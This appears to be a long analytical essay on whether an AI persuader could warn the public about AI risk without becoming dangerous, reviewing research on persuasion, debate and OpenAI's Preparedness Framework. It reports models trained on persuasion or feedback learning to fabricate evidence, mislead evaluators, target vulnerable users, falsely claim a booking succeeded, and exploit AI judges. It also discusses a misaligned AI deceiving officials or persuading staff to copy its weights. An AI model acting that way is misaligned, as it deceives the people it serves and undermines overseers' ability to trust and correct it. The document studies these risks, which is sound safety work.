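All the penalized models still improved much less at persuasion than the models trained on belief shift alone. Without the penalty, training raised belief shift by about 76% for Qwen3-4B and 132% for Qwen3-8B. The penalty also reduced coercion more than distortion, and distortion is the greater worry for a campaign whose purpose is to give an accurate warning.

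The last remedy was to teach the prosecutor to recognize fabricated claims. It learned to do so almost perfectly, but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. If the model can now recognize its own fabrications and still presents them, the training has turned hallucination into something closer to deception. By contrast, training with the penalty made the models behave better without making them much better at recognizing fabrications.

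### Whether the result would hold with people

The prosecutors in this experiment were small models. Qwen3-14B followed the same pattern, but nobody has repeated the experiment on a model as large as those leading companies sell. A larger model might find more honest arguments or tell more convincing lies.

The auditor also matters because the penalty depends on its findings. It was the same model as the juror, so if the juror missed a false claim, the auditor may have been more likely to miss it too. Human annotators who reviewed the auditor's findings on 30 transcripts agreed with 95% of them, but they might have noticed other things if they had read the transcripts without seeing those findings first.

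The biggest limitation is that the juror was an AI. It was told that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so it had no reason to doubt a surveillance video in an old trial, which a person would surely question. There was also no defense lawyer to object.

AI listeners also seem to respond to different things than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' judgments of when an argument would change someone's mind with whether it changed real people's minds, and finds only slight agreement. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility, and less to novelty and emotion, than people did. An invented expert or document might therefore work better on an AI juror than on a human one. In the UK experiment, telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive to people, so training with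 human listeners might reward lying less than training with AI listeners.

### Training on human approval

Some evidence comes from real people, though in a different kind of task. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict such ratings, and reward the first model for answers that the second rates highly.

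Wen and colleagues trained a model this way to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. They could consult the passage and earned a bonus for judging correctly. Training raised the share of answers they approved by 6 percentage points but barely improved accuracy. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41% of the old answers and 65% of the new ones. The model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions.

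Nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone. A detector that uses a model's internal activity was almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance at catching this unintended misleading output. That fits the finding that Wei and colleagues' prosecutors did not always recognize their own fabrications.

A persuader may also learn which people it can mislead. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users described a harmful habit, such as drug use, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged the habit in them, while giving everyone else sensible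 advice.

Ordinary testing can easily miss behavior that targets vulnerable users. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them (0.98⁵⁰). Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change in this chatbot, and mixing in safety training data did little to stop the behavior.

The team also tried removing harmful conversations from the training data, with mixed results. In one task, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and it learned to claim the booking had gone through. Filtering stopped that lie, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to recognize as misconduct. Similarly, penalizing an AI persuader could teach it to mislead people with true statements if the auditor looked only for false ones.

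In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to compete for an audience with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. They showed 20 simulated people two versions of each message, and the model learned from the version most of them preferred.

The gains in popularity were small. In the elections task, Llama's messages after training beat its earlier ones 54.9% of the time, while the share containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. On social media, Qwen's posts after training beat its earlier ones 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Disinformation increased in both cases even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Llama was an exception on social media, where its posts became more popular and the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

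El and Zou also tested one of the gains with people, who chose the trained Llama's sales pitches over those it wrote before training 56.2% of the time. Training on a simulated audience can therefore make a model more appealing to a real one. Their test doesn't show that people preferred the new pitches because of the false claims.

The studies found varying amounts of dishonesty, with the largest increases where the listener couldn't check anything and the reward was large, as in the Old Bailey game. The Llama exception and the popularity of logical appeals suggest that this kind of training often but not inevitably leads to dishonesty.

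### Debate as a check on persuaders

Giving the persuader an opponent changes what it gains by lying. Return to the invented witness who adds 0.25 to the juror's belief if nobody objects, and suppose that an opponent who exposes the witness lowers the juror's belief by 0.40. Lying then pays only if the chance of exposure is below

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.40) = 38%.

A true claim carries less of this risk, so a prosecutor that expects a competent opponent has a reason to be honest. This is the idea behind AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them.

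In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had human judges answer questions about short stories that the AI debaters had read and the judges had not. The judges were right 60% of the time without help. They were right 78% of the time after talking to a single AI consultant, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% of the time after a debate.

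The team also made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them write up to 16 drafts of each argument and keep the one that a preference model rated most convincing. This involved no further training. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts, because they improved more at defending wrong answers.

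Both the debaters and the consultants could quote from the story, and software marked whether each quotation was genuine. A lone consultant could still mislead the judge by choosing which passages to quote. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can point out what was left out. But Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without genuine quotations, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story, and the judge couldn't tell which was real.

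Debate also helps people outside this setup, though less. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, without a hidden text. They arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only slightly better than chance. Reading a lone consultant's case made no clear difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

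Results with weaker AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may have been due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation based on coding and logic problems. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, so developers may not need to run a full debate.

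Developers can also include the opponent in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini model on math problems and rewarded it for convincing a weaker AI judge that its answers were right. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

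The team then trained the same model to also play a critic, rewarded when the judge rejected an answer. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining.

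This worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

People have similar weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. Neither side could invent facts, but in most of the debates one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the manipulation had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so a typical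 attempt might have a smaller effect.

What listeners already know also matters. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, AI systems were equally persuasive for true and false answers when people were unsure, and less persuasive for false answers only when people were already confident of the truth. Most people know little about advanced AI, so they have little such protection against false claims about its dangers.

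For an AI persuader, the most promising version of this idea is probably a critic that sees the same evidence as the persuader, attacks each message during training, and can point out omissions as well as false statements. Kenton and colleagues showed that a critic helps on math problems, where researchers could compare the judge's verdicts with known answers. But nobody has a known answer for how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so developers would find it hard to tell whether the critic was making the persuader more honest or only better at satisfying the judge.

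How the persuader is used after training also matters. Opponents can answer public arguments about AI policy, but not what a chatbot tells a voter in private. There the chatbot is a lone consultant, unless its developers also show the voter a reply from the critic.

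## Whether mass persuasion could cause a catastrophe

Premise 4 is that a system equipped to deceive and manipulate is dangerous. A chatbot that misleads voters in private does some harm, but the premise requires much more. OpenAI's rules count thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as severe harm, and people who fear an AI takeover have something worse in mind. Changing minds doesn't kill anyone by itself, so persuasion would have to lead to damage on that scale indirectly. Writers on AI risk have proposed four ways this could happen: a government or campaign misuses a persuader, a misaligned AI wins over the people in charge, a society slowly loses its ability to reason together, or a well-meaning AI convinces everyone of something false.

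In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes tried to define how strong a dangerous persuader would be. The strongest kind is a charismatic avatar. About half the people who interacted with it would trust it more than any other source for the next few days, even after being warned that it might lie and fake its evidence. A weaker kind is a companion that influences someone's opinions as much as a charming, opinionated partner would. Another is an assistant so reliable in daily matters that its user lets it choose what news they see. Barnes gave a 15% chance that the avatar would be technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, and 30% each for the companion and the assistant, but called the numbers "very made-up".

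The experiments described so far tested nothing close to the avatar, and they were too short to be good evidence about companions and assistants. Barnes thinks the main limit on persuasion today is how much time a persuader can spend with each person. Canvassers barely change how Americans vote, but friends and partners probably have a large influence, and an AI can spend time with everyone.

### Misuse by governments and campaigns

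A campaign that reaches enough people doesn't need a very strong persuader. Going by the Wisconsin figures, today's chatbots might decide a close race if enough voters replied to them. But one bad election result is seldom a catastrophe, and voters can usually reverse it at the next election.

The covert campaigns that OpenAI has caught using its models have mostly failed to find an audience. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One produced comments and images blaming AI data centers for rising household electricity bills. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators also asked for code to log in and manage interactions automatically on several platforms. OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.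 The other group attacked American tariffs. OpenAI put it in Category One of the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations by how far they spread, because it stayed on one platform and reached no wider audience.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate Russian operation involving a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose "sovereignty index" flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site. Few people saw a typical post, though Telegram channels linked to the operation generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

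Generating text cheaply doesn't ensure that people will read it. In the cases covered by OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), engagement seemed to depend more on the posting accounts' popularity than on the use of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that distributing content often costs more than generating it, and that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated.

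These cases are limited evidence, because OpenAI can describe only the operations it catches, and a successful one might be better hidden. The operators also used AI mostly to write posts, while the large effects in experiments came from conversations. A state that managed to start millions of conversations might be much more persuasive.

Developers can make mass persuasion harder by training models to refuse to help with it. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Other models have been less likely to refuse. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade a user to join ISIS. A government can also train its own model without teaching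 it to refuse.

Misuse looks most dangerous in a country whose government already controls the media. Such a government can easily reach people and remove competing views, so it avoids the main obstacles that foreign operators face. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, schools use AI tutors that researchers have refined over years to instill an ideology, and companion apps steer adults the same way. A moderately persuasive system might be enough, since it could repeat its message every day from childhood. The result could be a very stable dictatorship, because the people who would have to undo it would have grown up with the tutors.

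A dictatorship would have trouble training an AI persuader. The developers need to know whether people's opinions have really changed, and people who live in fear say whatever is safe. In Barnes's central scenario, AI tutors are not much better at indoctrination than the schools they replace.

### A misaligned AI that wins over the people in charge

An AI that wanted power could concentrate on a few people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests the AI could back many ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who made progress. It could also wait for a crisis, as Lenin did. The post describes the heads of AI companies as the most obvious targets, because they expect AI to turn out well and tend to think highly of what they built. An AI that controlled such a company could hide spyware in the code that the company's models write for customers and reach almost a billion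 people through the company's chat service.

One commenter asked what an AI would do with the power of mass persuasion if it still needed humans to run the economy. The answer was that it would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the deployment of robots that could run things without people, and then take over. On this account, persuasion only gains the AI time and cooperation. The early stages would also look like success, since people would deploy robots quickly if alignment really had been solved.

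In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), Cody Rushing argues that such an AI would resemble a trusted adviser more than the salesman people tend to imagine. For example, a politician's AI might have repeatedly given good advice, including a warning about an infrastructure bill that the politician ignored with serious consequences. The AI then falsely reports that a longtime aide is disloyal. A think tank's charts and many letters from constituents support the claim, but the same AI is behind all of them. The politician has good reasons to believe the lie even if the AI is not especially eloquent.

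A small experiment by Jones and colleagues gives this some support. An AI adviser argued for the right answer to four questions, and participants learned after each one that it had been right. It then discussed a question they had been especially unsure about. When it argued for a false answer, it shifted their confidence toward that answer by 46 points on average, compared with 23 points for an adviser that had been right only half the time. These averages come from 24 and 21 people, so the difference is uncertain. In another experiment by the team, participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time, and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones.

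A sceptical commenter on Rushing's post pointed out that governments already rely on technical advisers who exaggerate threats in their own field or have political biases, and that democracies survive even though politicians trust these advisers too much or too little. The commenter expected AI to cause similar problems unless events became so complicated that leaders had to defer to it on nearly everything. Even then, the commenter thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for deferring to a very competent system. Rushing, who was imagining AI that outperforms people at every remote job, agreed that it might not need to be especially persuasive.

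If so, much of the danger comes from general competence and access to powerful people, and an AI persuader that only discusses AI risk with voters would have neither. This weakens premise 4 for a narrow system in a public campaign, but not for a system meant to win over governments, which would probably need months of access and a record of good advice.

Officials can dismiss an AI adviser that lies to them if they discover the lie before the adviser controls what they would need to stop it. A second AI from another developer could check the adviser's claims, provided that the two did not collude and the officials never came to rely on only one of them. But offices face competitive pressure to skip such checks, because an office that trusts its AI will work faster than one that doesn't.

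### Slow damage to public reasoning

A third possibility is gradual and involves many persuaders. Persuasion tools and the defenses against them both improve, but the tools improve slightly faster. Political and religious movements use the tools to win converts and, perhaps more often, to keep existing members. Many members use the tools on themselves because they want to be more faithful to the cause.

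Small advantages in persuasion can matter because they compound. If AI makes a movement's ideas spread 10% better each time people pass them on, the movement reaches about 2.6 times as many people after ten rounds (1.1¹⁰) as it otherwise would, and about 10.8 times as many after 25. Rivals with equally good tools would offset some of this advantage, but the largest movements would probably have the most money and data. Even if no movement grew, AI persuasion might make it harder for people to leave the one they were in.

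Barnes adds that ideologies currently pass from person to person with many errors. Children drift from their parents' beliefs, converts lose interest, and facts eventually contradict false ideas. Persuasive AI could weaken all of these effects, and people might then avoid outside views altogether for fear that a rival's AI would manipulate them. Such a society would be worse at handling any large problem, including dangerous AI, and more prone to war.

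The damage might be reversible at first, but Barnes suspects there is a point of no return, after which whoever controls the persuasive systems can also take over any attempt to certify which AIs are truthful. If so, the outcome would depend largely on whether people came to rely on honest assistants, which could filter out manipulation, before manipulative ones became strong.

People have had similar fears about earlier technologies. Some historians say the printing press helped cause Europe's religious wars and radio helped twentieth-century dictators, but both also spread knowledge, and societies learned to live with them. Barnes thinks worries about declining public reasoning have usually been wrong, and doubts that social media increases polarization. It is also mildly reassuring that AI's effects faded in the contest with expert persuaders, though a system that people talk to every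 day could renew its influence before it faded. An experiment lasting minutes can't show what happens over decades, so this remains the most speculative of the routes that need only weak persuasion.

### A well-meaning AI that is wrong

An AI might also do lasting harm while trying to help. Barnes suspected that the bigger risk from persuasion comes from this scenario, where developers have solved alignment in a narrow sense but people still can't tell good philosophical arguments from bad ones.

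If a brilliant and trusted AI mistakenly believed that AI systems can't suffer and convinced everyone of this, people might mistreat vast numbers of feeling beings. The opposite mistake could lead people to give up a great deal for programs that feel nothing.

Training may make such mistakes more likely. A developer who wants an AI to be good at moral philosophy might have it write arguments for professional philosophers to grade. This would reward the AI for convincing the philosophers, whether or not its arguments were correct. People who grade engineering designs eventually learn of their errors, because badly designed bridges fall down, but a mistaken moral theory may never fail in a way its believers would notice.

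Causing a catastrophe through mass persuasion would take very strong persuasion, because the AI would have to convince experts and other AI systems and keep them convinced. But it would meet less resistance than a hostile system, because nobody would suspect a plot. The harm could also be permanent, since people who have adopted the wrong values see no reason to change them back.

One proposed safeguard is to include questions with provable answers in training and penalize the AI whenever it wins approval for a wrong answer. Ideally, the AI would learn to be convincing only when it was right, but it might instead learn which questions have provable answers and be careful only with those.

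An AI persuader could do harm even if it worked exactly as its developers intended. If advanced AI is less dangerous than they believe, a successful campaign would deprive the world of medicines and wealth for no good reason.

### The symmetry argument

The four routes need different amounts of persuasion, but so does the rescue that the proposal promises. Let *R* be the least persuasive strength that would get governments to halt AI, and *H* the least that would let a misaligned system or a malicious user do comparable harm. A persuader of strength *s* can carry out the rescue without being dangerous only if

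*R* ≤ *s* < *H*.

An AI persuader could be able to prevent a catastrophe but unable to cause one only if prevention takes less persuasive ability. According to the symmetry argument, the two take about the same ability, because in both cases the persuader has to get powerful people to do something drastic they would not otherwise do. If so, a system too weak to cause a catastrophe would also be too weak to prevent one.

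Preventing a catastrophe through persuasion may be harder than causing one, because prevention requires more people to agree. Suppose five governments matter and a persuader has the same independent chance, *p*, of winning over each. A worldwide halt requires all five, which has probability *p*⁵, while an AI looking for one powerful ally needs at least one, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵.

| Chance with each government | All five agree | At least one agrees |
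|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | 99.97% |

The calculation exaggerates the difference. Governments influence one another, so the fifth would be easier to convince after the first four had signed, and a country that controlled the supply of advanced chips could achieve a lot alone. Capturing one government would also not yet be a catastrophe, since the other four could resist it. But a defender of the proposal still has to explain why the same persuasive strength would be more effective at preventing a catastrophe than at causing one.

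### Whether true claims are easier to argue for

The most appealing explanation is that the warning is true. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues test whether truth helps, and in their early rounds GPT-4o was about as good at talking people into conspiracy theories as out of them. The team then repeated the test with newer models and permission to invent evidence. (The last two columns cover conversations in which the model's instructions were to support the theory.)

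| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | Conversations in which it tried to support the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 97% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88% | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 94% | 82% |

Truth gave no consistent advantage here. GPT-5.2, however, tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against it, so belief in it fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a model that tends to resist this kind of misuse, but that doesn't protect against someone who uses a different model.

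Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments weakened its case for conspiracy theories. But a misaligned AI or a hostile government would ignore that instruction, so it doesn't hinder them from causing harm.

Corrections after the conversation did help. When a model had talked people into a theory, the researchers told them so and had a second AI rebut the model's false claims. In the experiment with the unrestricted GPT-4o, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the next experiment, one participant who was unsure whether the government uses chemtrails to control behavior went from 49% confident to 99% after talking to the AI, then to 10% after the correction. When the AI had instead debunked a theory, corrections did not undo the effect.

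The AI also had more effect on what people were willing to say publicly when it argued for the truth. The team asked participants to draft a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would publicly support it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22.2. After the AI argued for the theory, public support rose by at most 8.8 points, which could have been chance. Costello and colleagues think people may be more cautious about what they share than about what they privately believe, since spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. Nobody published the posts, so these figures measure only what people said they would do.

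True beliefs may also last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an earlier experiment in which AI lowered 2,190 people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect lasted at least two months. This can't be fairly compared with how long false beliefs last, because Costello and colleagues corrected those immediately for ethical reasons.

There is some evidence that true claims survive better in a society where people hear corrections and care about their reputations. But these experiments tested corrections under unusually favorable conditions. The corrections came within minutes and began by telling people that the AI had misled them, which a real deceiver would not admit.

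It is also unclear which side of the experiment a warning about AI resembles, because fact-checkers can't settle it as they can a claim about chemtrails. A claim that a few companies are endangering the world might sound like a conspiracy theory to many listeners, and the companies would offer their own corrections. If the public couldn't tell sound corrections from unsound ones, a true warning would have little advantage over a false reassurance.

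### Audiences that already lean one way

Many people already worry about AI, so a persuader might also need less strength for the rescue. If a campaign only has to turn that worry into action, as the petition experiments mostly did, *R* could be quite low.

Harmful causes have sympathetic audiences too. A government that wants a war can appeal to existing fears of a rival, and an AI trying to convince its developers that it is safe is telling them what they hope to hear. The Chinese data-center campaign focused on electricity prices because Americans were already worried about them, and it still failed, so a persuader needs a way to reach even a receptive audience. Foreign campaigns like that one may also make it easier for opponents to dismiss genuine concern about AI as foreign manipulation.

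Under Yudkowsky's conditions, a weak pivotal act must be something people can't already do. The closer the public is to demanding a halt, the less it needs a superhuman persuader, and human organizers with ordinary chatbots might be enough. A low *R* makes the rescue easier, but it also weakens the case for building anything new.

### Open advocacy and rebuttal

An honest campaign can say who runs it, publish its arguments and invite opponents to answer them, while a malicious one usually has to hide its origins, which takes effort and can fail. The Russian operators told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues to their nationality, but OpenAI still traced them. If open debate discredits false claims more often than true ones, it raises *H* more than *R*, and there may be a range of strengths at which a persuader can help without being able to do comparable harm.

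Public debate seems most likely to protect against an AI persuader when decisions are slow and public, as with elections and new laws. Journalists and rival experts then have time to respond, and Costello and colleagues found that responses can work very well. Debate is much less likely to help when a few people decide in private on the advice of one AI. A developer who relied on public debate would therefore also have to keep the persuader from talking to anyone in private. The safety would then come from the debate and that restriction, not from the persuader being weak.

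Rebuttal also makes the rescue harder, because the campaign's opponents can use AI too, and people who hear both sides may keep roughly the views they started with. A halt requires governments to change course, so AI development would continue if neither side won people over.

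## OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

In 2023, OpenAI included persuasion among the dangers it tests for before releasing a model, but it removed persuasion from that list in 2025. The rules for this testing are in its Preparedness Framework, which covers capabilities that could cause severe harm. Under the framework, OpenAI must measure some kinds of capability, called tracked categories, before it releases a model, and must add safeguards or stop if the model reaches a dangerous level.

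### The first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated December 18, 2023, had four tracked categories: cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and a combined category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It dealt with catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people.

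Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. OpenAI was concerned largely because a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. It therefore defined most of its risk levels by the kind of human persuasion that a model could make cheap.

| Level | How well the model persuades | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
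| Low | Like a low-quality article | Little effect, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like a typical op-ed, or a conversation with a random person | Help for biased journalism, voter turnout campaigns and scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Well enough to get almost anyone to act against their own interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

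OpenAI did not define "country-wide change agent", but the phrase suggests someone like the leader of a successful national movement. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or lower in every category, and could keep developing it only if that risk was High or lower.

OpenAI illustrated the process with a hypothetical new model that reaches High risk for persuasion. The testing team reports this to a Safety Advisory Group, which agrees and proposes safeguards. OpenAI's leadership then holds back the release until the safeguards bring the risk down to Medium, and the company tightens its security so that foreign disinformation groups can't steal the model.

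These rules would have complicated the proposal to build an AI persuader. An AI that could persuade several governments to change course would presumably have been rated at least High. Safeguards that made it less persuasive would also have made it less useful to the campaign, although OpenAI was willing to consider releasing a risky model only to trusted users. A Critical rating would have depended partly on whether the persuader's warning was true, because a government that avoids a real catastrophe is acting in its own interest. But the levels describe capability, and it would be hard to show that such a system could persuade people only of things that were good for them.

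The persuasion category also included deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or information. OpenAI's examples of possible tests included whether months of talking to a digital "friend" changed someone's politics and whether a phishing email got employees to enter their passwords. Another was whether a model could persuade OpenAI's staff to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a new location. The category therefore covered both a chatbot that sways voters and a misaligned model that persuades staff to copy it out of the company. There is a similar connection in Premise 3, which is that the ability to persuade also equips a system to deceive.

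### The ratings

In its published safety reports, OpenAI rated GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion, the highest rating that allowed a release. GPT-4o's written messages narrowly crossed from Low to Medium, while its voice, which was less persuasive than a human speaker, stayed at Low.

The ratings may have understated what a determined campaign could achieve. OpenAI had promised to test versions of each model that it had trained further for the misuse in question. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, writes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI ignored this part of the promise. Even small models became noticeably more persuasive when researchers trained them to persuade.

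Current models would probably score higher. In the contest with expert persuaders, AI systems did better than both ordinary people and elite debaters, which is clearly above the 2023 Medium standard for a conversation. The High standard was a country-wide change agent, but nobody knows how many points that would be worth, and the scale had nothing between that and a random stranger. OpenAI had dropped the scale by the time these results appeared. Otherwise, it would have had to define High or explain why a model that outperformed elite debaters was still only Medium.

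### Version 2

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* came out on April 15, 2025. It now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI kept only the High and Critical levels because it had not used Low and Medium in running the framework.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, regrets the loss of the lower levels, which let outsiders see how capabilities were growing before models became dangerous. He had estimated that the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo was Low for persuasion, and OpenAI rated later models Medium, so the visible change in persuasion had occurred in the lower half of the scale.

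Version 2 defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 definition had the same dollar figure and referred to "many individuals" instead of thousands, so a higher bar for harm can't explain much of the change. The larger change was a list of five criteria, partly inspired by Meta's safety framework. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five.

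| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | OpenAI can identify a way for frontier AI to cause severe harm through this capability |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A plausible scenario reaches the threshold for severe harm |
| Net new | People could not already do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm immediately, or have no feasible way to remedy it |

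A capability that does not meet these criteria can still be a research category if it might cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to work out how such a capability could cause harm and to develop better tests for it. The research categories include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and nuclear and radiological capabilities, which OpenAI moved from the tracked list.

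OpenAI neither tracks persuasion nor includes it on its research list. If persuasion fails one of the five criteria for tracking, that would explain why OpenAI doesn't track it, but not why it is missing from the research list, which is for capabilities that don't meet all five.

### OpenAI's reasons and substitutes

OpenAI explained its decision in one paragraph, which states that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but doesn't name a criterion. Under the first framework, staff who proposed a change were supposed to summarize the evidence for and against it. OpenAI may have done this internally, but the paragraph includes no figures on how persuasive its models were or might become.

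*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, lists three measures that OpenAI uses instead of tracking persuasion. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views. The company also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse, including covert influence operations. The framework itself adds that OpenAI will keep studying its models' persuasive and emotional effects on users.

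OpenAI also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops ways to record where images and other content came from, and it supported bills on this subject in Florida and California. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) still has a section on deepfakes and the origin of content.

These measures suit some persuasion risks much better than others. Investigators have caught influence operations from China and Russia, but only after the operations had begun, and they can see only activity on OpenAI's own systems. Records of a video's origin might help a voter recognize a fake, but they would do little about a text conversation that changes someone's mind through a long series of claims. Experiments have found the largest effects in conversations of this kind.

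Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with many of the ordinary problems of persuasion, but he argues that OpenAI should still track the extreme ones. If a model could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest, society could not cope even with warning. Usage rules would do little to stop a misaligned model, because they restrict what people ask for, and the model could manipulate people without being asked. Training it to follow the Model Spec might make it less inclined to manipulate people, but it would still be able to.

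The rules could also hinder an honest AI persuader. Using ChatGPT to convince voters and legislators to halt AI development is political campaigning, and much of it would be lobbying. OpenAI therefore restricts this use of its models, and it no longer commits to measuring how well they could do it.

### Applying the five criteria

OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails, so each is worth checking. The answer depends on whether we consider today's chatbots or persuasion at the old Critical level. Both matter, because OpenAI tracks capabilities before they become dangerous. In April 2025 it said that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, but it tracked those areas anyway. So the weakness of current persuaders is not enough reason to exclude persuasion.

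Persuasion seems to meet the **plausible** criterion, which only requires OpenAI to identify a way for the capability to lead to severe harm. OpenAI described one in its 2023 framework when it warned that superhuman persuasion could be used to control nation-states. A trusted AI adviser could also start a war by lying to a leader about a rival's plans.

Probably the best reason for not tracking persuasion is that its potential harm is hard to measure. To test for hacking, researchers can build a copy of a company's network and see whether a model breaks in, so the test closely resembles the harm itself. OpenAI's biological tests are less direct, but they cover particular steps toward a weapon, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. A persuasion test might show that a ten-minute chat moves people by 12 points, but the harm that could do depends on how many people the system reaches, how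 often it talks to them and how quickly the effect fades.

Even the choice of what to measure is difficult. In the petition experiments, the prompt that worked well for changing opinions produced the fewest signatures, so a model's score could depend heavily on which outcome the testers chose. In the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quote an anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI who thought the change was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

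Practical concerns may also have influenced the decision. Version 2 puts more weight on automated tests because OpenAI now releases models more often, but a good persuasion experiment needs many human participants. Simulated listeners are faster and cheaper, but they don't respond to arguments quite as people do.

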